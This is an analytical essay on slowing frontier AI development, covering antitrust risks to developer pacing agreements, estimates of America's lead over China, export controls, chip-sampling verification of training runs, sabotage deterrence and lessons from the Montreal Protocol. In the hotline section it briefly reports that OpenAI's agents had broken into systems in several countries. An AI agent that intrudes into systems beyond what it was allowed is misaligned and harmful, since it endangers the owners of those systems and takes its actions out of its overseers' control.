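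The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less than it would be under competition. The complaint relies on press reports, the executives' public statements about pacing, and Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law. The plaintiffs treat the remark as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for a waiver as a sign that they intended to. Stan adds that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

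The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down by itself, ask for regulation or even seek an antitrust exemption. These concessions help their case under the rule of reason, because they point to less restrictive ways of making AI safer. The developers would naturally reply that slowing down alone doesn't work, but that amounts to arguing that competition itself is unsafe, a defense the Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers*.

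The plaintiffs' weakest point is proving an agreement, because developers can endorse a direction without agreeing on a pace, and Hassabis said at the time that the details needed work. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar conduct by competitors. But in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Court found that film distributors had conspired when each accepted a proposal that it knew the others had also received. Lehane's confirmation could matter more than the public endorsements if the private talks covered pace as well as safety methods.

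Harm will also be difficult to prove. The plaintiffs need to show that the models would have improved faster without an agreement, and OpenAI had already paused some training in August for its own reasons. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when employees of several developers signed the statement asking for help with pacing, but employees do not commit their employers to anything by petitioning a government.

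No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December. Companies in this position usually first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would be a violation. If the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents.

Even a weak claim of this kind can discourage cooperation, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. In the example with two developers, an agreement to be careful is worth 15 to each. If it cost each developer's customers just over 5, triple damages would cancel the gain. The plaintiffs also want a court order against the alleged agreement, which could matter more than damages to companies this rich.

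### From shared findings to shared speed

Developers can cooperate in many ways without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. The table shows the main forms of cooperation and how much risk each carries under American law.

| Form of cooperation | Likely legal test | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason | Low, if companies leave out prices and release plans |
| Joint safety research | Rule of reason | Low, especially with notice to the government |
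| Setting safety standards | Rule of reason | Low to moderate, depending on whom the standard excludes |
| Agreeing release dates | Possibly illegal per se | High |
| Agreeing research speed | Possibly illegal per se | High, with little precedent |

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Felstead thinks this kind of cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. The risk grows when companies exchange commercial plans. Under a pacing agreement, each developer needs to know how fast the others are moving, but sharing research schedules gives rivals the sort of information that helps a cartel. An independent evaluator that reported only whether each company had kept within its limit would reduce this problem.

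The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a contract for joint research. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, they can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But the act does not protect agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a member's products, or most agreements that restrict its other research. It would cover two developers that built a better test for deception together, but probably not if they also promised to delay their next models until the test was ready.

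A 2004 amendment extended this protection to organisations that set standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. Such companies have sometimes used safety standards against competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipe. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to shield them from an antitrust claim. The standards meetings planned under the White House Accord would carry a similar risk if the signatories chose tests that only the largest companies could afford.

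For pauses, the risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that a developer should pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that its rivals should then pause work on similar models. Felstead compared four versions of their scheme:

- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause, a court could find the contract illegal per se.
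- If each company signs separately with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, much as a direct agreement would.
- If a law requires the pause, the companies do not violate antitrust law by obeying.

The legally safest of the three private versions is also the least likely to work. A pause holds better when companies commit to it, notify one another, allow checks and punish anyone who breaks it. But Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

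Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days before using new models for research is therefore fairly safe legally if the company made it alone. A public offer to wait longer if rivals do the same is riskier. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. The FTC didn't need to show that the rival had accepted.

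### Guidance, an exemption or neither

Many antitrust specialists think developers need no new exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that several existing routes give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under current law. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, since developers' own incentives had not made it safe.

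The most common view in that exchange was that agencies should explain what they will allow. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a "business review letter" on whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. One expert asked for prompt replies, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies. A third preferred guidance to an exemption because an agency can withdraw outdated guidance, while a bad statute may last for decades. The same expert objected to letting officials weigh lost competition against safety at all, since they would then face requests to weigh every other social goal.

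The agencies had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. In 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Restoring the old guidelines would help little, because their "safety zones" covered partners with no more than 20% of a market, or research projects with at least three independent rivals. A pact among the leading developers would fail both tests, by a wider margin as more of them joined.

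Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers in *Buist*, or state attorneys general, which is the best argument for an exemption. Congress created one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent for AI, which would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. That wording fits shared safety findings well but probably wouldn't cover a promise to slow down. Felstead suggests going further by amending the 1993 act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review.

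The politics are unfavourable to an antitrust exemption. Senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted it when the subscribers sued. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

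That attitude also makes an older route unlikely. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies, but using it to slow AI development would require an administration that wanted a slowdown.

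*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". It proposes instead to structure their safety talks as an interim measure until Washington has "real leadership". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned whether companies are sincere when they ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

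The legal risk is real, since the lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay, but that alone doesn't justify an exemption. An exemption would let the companies choose the pace, whom to include, and when to stop. It would also leave any developer outside the agreement free to race. If the companies mainly want everyone to slow down, a law that sets the limit would serve them better.

### What a ruling, a letter or a statute would settle

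An early ruling in *Buist* would probably settle less than either side hopes. If the judge dismisses the case because the executives only expressed similar opinions, companies will know that they can endorse pacing in public, but not whether they may sign a pact. If the case goes ahead, the judge may have to decide whether an agreement on research speed is illegal per se. A decision on that question would be the most useful, but it could take years and would not bind other courts.

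The Justice Department could send the companies a letter much sooner, stating what it intended to do about a specific design, such as separate contracts with a common auditor. A later administration could change that position, and subscribers could still sue.

A statute would remove most of the uncertainty. Section 1 applies to agreements, and a company that waits 60 days because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its competitors. Companies may campaign together for such a law, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint lobbying. Congress would also be deciding that competition in this field needs a limit, a judgment that *Professional Engineers* left to Congress.

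The law itself would have to set the limit. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised. A president's encouragement at a signing ceremony would therefore not protect AI developers. A statute requiring a 60-day wait would also not protect companies that met privately and agreed to wait 90 days.

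## Can national rules work while states compete?

A statute could let American developers slow down together without breaking antitrust law, but it would not bind a developer in Beijing. Critics of pacing argue that if a country restrains its developers, it will lose the lead to one that doesn't.

Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that falling behind in AI is more dangerous than falling behind in the nuclear arms race was. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks a country that falls behind in AI might never catch up. During the Cold War, the United States could make up a shortage of missiles by building more. Brose argues that AI is different because each generation helps to build the next, so the country with the better models also improves faster.

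If the two players in the example are states and a lead lasts forever, the winner takes the whole prize of 100 instead of 80. A fast state with a careful rival can then expect 85, and the rival nothing. Whatever the rival does, a state can expect 35 more from being fast than from being careful, compared with 18 more before.

Amodei accepts part of this argument, so he says democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided a disaster, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

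### How long the American lead is

The most careful public estimates of America's lead over China in AI models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre. CAISI gives American and Chinese models the same tests and combines the results using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. The lead is roughly the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyberattack skills, it matched a Claude model only four months older. In the spring, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

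Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the gap between US and Chinese AI has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Estimates from the autumn are further apart and rest more on judgment. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months.

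Many news reports give the gap as a percentage, which is much less informative. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. But in December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, a gap of about 28%. Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) explains in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Artificial Analysis had added harder tasks in October. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one.

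The gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in CAISI's results depends heavily on the test. On a set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Easy tests can hide differences between strong models because strong models all score close to 100% on them.

Rankings of models on popular uses can mislead in the same way. In July, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at designing web pages. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a simulated attack on a company's network in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

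### How much delay a lead allows

Suppose that American developers lead by *L* months and slow to a fraction *q* of their former speed, while Chinese developers keep theirs. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *q* months every month and lasts for

*L* / (1 − *q*) months.

A six-month lead would allow either a complete stop for six months or a year of development at half speed. The 90-day wait that Amodei recommends could stretch a 120-day development cycle to 210 days, slowing development to 57% of full speed.

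| Basis of the estimate | Lead | Time at half speed | Time with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's judgment, October 2026 | 2–3 months | 4–6 months | 5–7 months |
| Tests of GLM-5.2, summer 2026 | 6 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| Average since 2023 | 7 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | 8 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| Highest estimate, November 2026 | 9 months | 18 months | 21 months |

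The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would take almost five years to use up a six-month lead, so the objection is much weaker against a short waiting period than against a long halt.

In Gan's model, a delay of just under six months greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe when developers also did more safety research. That delay would fit within the lead that CAISI measured, but not within Zhang's estimate of two to three months. A cautious government would also want to keep some of its lead in reserve. All of these estimates of the lead compare public models, and either country's developers may have much better ones that they use only internally.

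### What a country gains by giving up safety rules

If leads are short, abandoning safety rules to protect them may achieve little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this practice the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow innovation substantially, and moving faster without them makes a country more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. His main evidence that leads don't last is that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

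More recent figures complicate that evidence. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), but the December scores put it far higher. Measured in months, the lead has shrunk at times but has not disappeared. Abiri is still right that a government that repeals a safety law for a few months' advantage may lose the advantage and be left without the law. But a short lead is also a reason to be cautious about slowing down, because a country could lose it before safety researchers finish their work.

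Ordinary safety rules seem to use up very little of America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts their cost at perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. That estimate is probably too low for the strictest safeguards, since OpenAI's new monitoring alone increases its computing needs by about 20%, but even 20% is small compared with a tenfold advantage.

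The American advantage in computing power may matter more than the lead in months. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one for the two countries as a whole in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If the American company slowed to half speed, it would still move at about 95% of its rival's pace, and a six-month lead would take ten years to disappear.

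This is too optimistic. If American companies really moved almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown quickly, but it has stayed within a few months of Epoch AI's average for most of the time since 2023. Chinese companies have probably made up much of the difference by learning from American ones. They can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that a White House adviser accused Kimi's developer of distilling Anthropic's models.

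Copying also limits what China could gain from an American slowdown. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to learn from. A developer that only copied could catch up with a paused leader but couldn't overtake it. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that American restraint might work nearly as well as a global agreement, though its author calls this speculation. Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

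If spies copied an American model's parameters, a six-month lead could disappear overnight. Parrack argues that developers are not on course to withstand theft by a determined state, and that a slower pace would give them time to improve their security. A country that used one month of a six-month lead to improve security might therefore keep more of its lead than one that never slowed down.

### A danger to both countries

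An AI disaster could harm both China and the United States, whoever caused it, so each government has a reason to want the other to be careful. But that risk isn't always enough to make either government careful on its own. If the winner takes everything, a state with a careful rival still gains by rushing unless rushing brings more than a 50% chance of disaster.

China's government has so far refused to slow down AI development. After Amodei's September essay, its foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow down as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, see this partly as opposition to American containment, and think China's position may change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

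China regulates AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven agencies issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must respect "core socialist values", protect personal data and avoid discrimination. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. In practice, officials examine chatbots before the public can use them, which no American law requires.

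The accompanying technical requirements of 2024 are unusually specific. They list 31 risks and require a provider to keep at least 2,000 test questions. When testers sample 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider must also keep a separate set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.

These rules were not designed to slow a race. The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer can build and use a powerful model internally without complying with them. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2025 does discuss losing control of AI, but it is non-binding guidance.

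CAISI's tests suggest that China's rules have not led to strong safeguards against catastrophic misuse. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, and in ten agentic tasks it never refused to help develop a cyberattack. People who download an open model can also remove its safeguards. But China already has agencies that can block a product launch, so it could extend that system to dangerous capabilities faster than a country that had to create one.

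### Do developers leave strict countries?

Some opponents of national rules expect developers to move abroad, a practice economists call regulatory arbitrage. Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, warns in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that companies may move their work to countries with weaker requirements, but he gives no examples.

The European Union is the best place to look for evidence that regulation drives developers away. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. No leading developer has moved its headquarters out of the EU because of the Act, though hardly any had been based there. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in several European cities. The Act covers models sold in the EU wherever they are developed, so a company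 that moved its laboratory elsewhere would still have to comply if it kept selling there.

Withholding products is more common. Google released its Bard chatbot in most of the world in May 2023 but waited until July in the EU, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its AI features for European iPhones, blaming a competition law, and released them the following April. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not offer European companies its next models that handle images, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, still excluded those companies.

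Most of these disputes concerned privacy or competition law, so they are weak evidence about safety rules. They suggest that strict rules can keep some products out of a region, or delay them, without slowing development elsewhere. The think tank Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European rules, has yet to appear in AI.

A federal rule would be harder for developers to escape than a state rule, which is one reason to prefer it. A developer could move from California to Texas more easily than from the United States to China. The largest developers have most of their staff, investors and data centres in the United States, and the US government controls the export of the chips they would need abroad.

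### Export controls

The United States can try to lengthen its lead without China's consent by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that if such controls produced a two-year lead, developers could spend six months of it on safety. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control that could let China catch up.

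Export controls have had some effect. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to remain behind through 2028, partly because it can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. It also expects China to rely partly on smuggled chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that controls have slowed China substantially without stopping it. A Chinese company may still gather enough chips to train one impressive model even if China doesn't have enough for all its research and customers.

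A longer lead results in more caution only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Washington could instead use it to stay further ahead, and the developers in Gan's model raced with one another even without a foreign rival. Controls don't address distillation, which Anthropic also wants governments to disrupt.

Bauschard sees a greater danger in an overwhelming American lead, which could look to China like "a closing window". Chinese leaders might then attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Export controls can therefore allow more time for safety work but also make a conflict more likely.

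### Agreements that rivals can check

Amodei would keep the export controls while seeking an agreement with China. Chatham House thinks a binding agreement is unlikely at present, because the American government doesn't want to restrain its companies and China can't accept outsiders inspecting its models and training methods. An evaluator like METR would look like a spy if it worked inside a Chinese company while the American government waited for its results.

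Inspectors may not need to see the models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify limits on large training runs by inspecting chips:

1. Governments keep track of where advanced chips go after they leave the factory.
2. While a chip is training a model, it occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model's parameters.
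3. The developer keeps a record of the training run.
4. Inspectors sample some chips and check that the fingerprints match the record, by repeating a small part of the training on equipment both sides trust.

The number of chips they need to sample is surprisingly small. If a secret project uses a fraction *f* of a country's chips, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with probability

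1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a secret project used 5% of the chips, a sample of about 60 has a 95% chance of including one of them. This works only if the inspectors know about all the chips. They could sample thousands and find nothing if the project used smuggled chips, or Chinese-made chips that never appeared on the register. Counting computing power would also miss progress from better algorithms.

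Past treaties give reasons for both hope and doubt. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that nuclear safeguards were meant for rivals as well as friends. But talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Frontier AI, like nuclear technology, requires large, expensive facilities to develop, but a finished model is easier to copy and hide than a pathogen.

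### Threats of sabotage

States might also have less reason to hurry AI development if they expect rivals to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with attacks on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

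In the example, sabotage would work like a regulator's power to block a release. If its chance of success were above about 35%, it would deter a state with a careful rival from moving fast, even without a treaty.

The threat of sabotage works only if a state detects a rival's dangerous AI project in time, and such a project is harder to detect than a missile launch. Neither side would know exactly how much progress the other would tolerate. A state that feared sabotage might hide its work or spread it over many sites, which would make accidents harder to notice. A mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers. Deterrence may discourage an open bid for dominance, but it is a poor way to enforce modest limits on the pace of development, because no government is likely to bomb a data centre over a thing as small as a company waiting 50 days instead of 60.

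### Hotlines and shared principles

Smaller measures are already under way. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems in several countries. If such agents entered a Chinese hospital's network, China might mistake this for an American attack. The hotline wouldn't slow AI development in either country, but a quick call could prevent retaliation, provided the American government knew about the incident and China believed its explanation.

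Britain wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, an advantage over any agreement limited to democracies. But the G20 works by consensus and can't punish a member, so the compact would probably have the same weakness as the White House Accord. Its most useful result might be a common definition of an incident, because without one neither side would know when to use the hotline.

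### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol changed what states gained by staying out of it. Governments agreed to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Without that change, a country that stayed out could have kept selling CFCs, and products that contained them, while others paid for replacements.

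The negotiators prevented this by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. From 1993, most members also refused to buy listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992.

The number of members mattered because each new member increased the trade a country lost by staying out. Suppose that ten countries would each gain 18 by staying out, but that an outsider loses trade worth 3 with every member. A country does better outside if three others have joined, because it loses only 9, but better inside if seven have joined, because it would lose 21 by staying out. Countries therefore hold back until membership reaches a certain size and then have a reason to join quickly. The treaty allowed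 for this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

Money helped as well. In 1990 richer countries created a fund to pay for new equipment in poorer ones, which also had ten extra years to comply. The fund was to grow from $160 million to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country in the United Nations eventually ratified it.

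Korea could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining, whereas China faces American chip controls however carefully its companies behave. To copy the Montreal incentive, the United States and its allies would have to offer China chips in return for verified restraint. Unlike access to the refrigerator market, that reward would be dangerous, because China could use the chips to develop AI faster if it later cheated. Companies that expected the controls to end would also have a reason to keep up their Chinese business in the meantime.

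Restraint was also cheaper with CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting them would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and CFCs gave nobody military power. The most capable AI has no substitute. Only two countries lead the field, so a large group of members can't easily get the last outsider to join.

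Violations of the CFC ban could also be detected from a distance. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of a banned CFC had risen, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. AI development leaves no comparable trace in the air, although inspectors might learn something from large data centres' electricity use.

### Measuring the lead and testing restraint

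Much of the dispute depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American models. Researchers could test this by comparing how well Chinese models perform on abilities that American companies have released and on abilities they have developed but not yet released. If the Chinese models were consistently weaker on the unreleased abilities and improved soon after each American release, they would probably be relying on American models, and the United States could slow down with less fear of being overtaken. If they did equally well on both, Amodei's limit would be a serious constraint. A short American pause would not settle the question, because Chinese companies could keep catching up with models already on the market whether they were copying or not.

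CAISI could also repeat its tests every few months, using the same difficult tasks and including internal American models. It could then report whether the lead was two months or nine. Democracies could keep the 90-day wait without falling behind for about five months with a two-month lead, or almost two years with a nine-month lead.

Testing whether China would accept checks is easier than predicting it. The Chinese and US governments could begin with a single data centre in each country, let each side's inspectors try to detect a training run the other had hidden, and compare the results. A failed trial would show which part of the method needed work. If either government refused even a trial that protected its models, people who doubt that states can restrain one another would have much better evidence than they have now.
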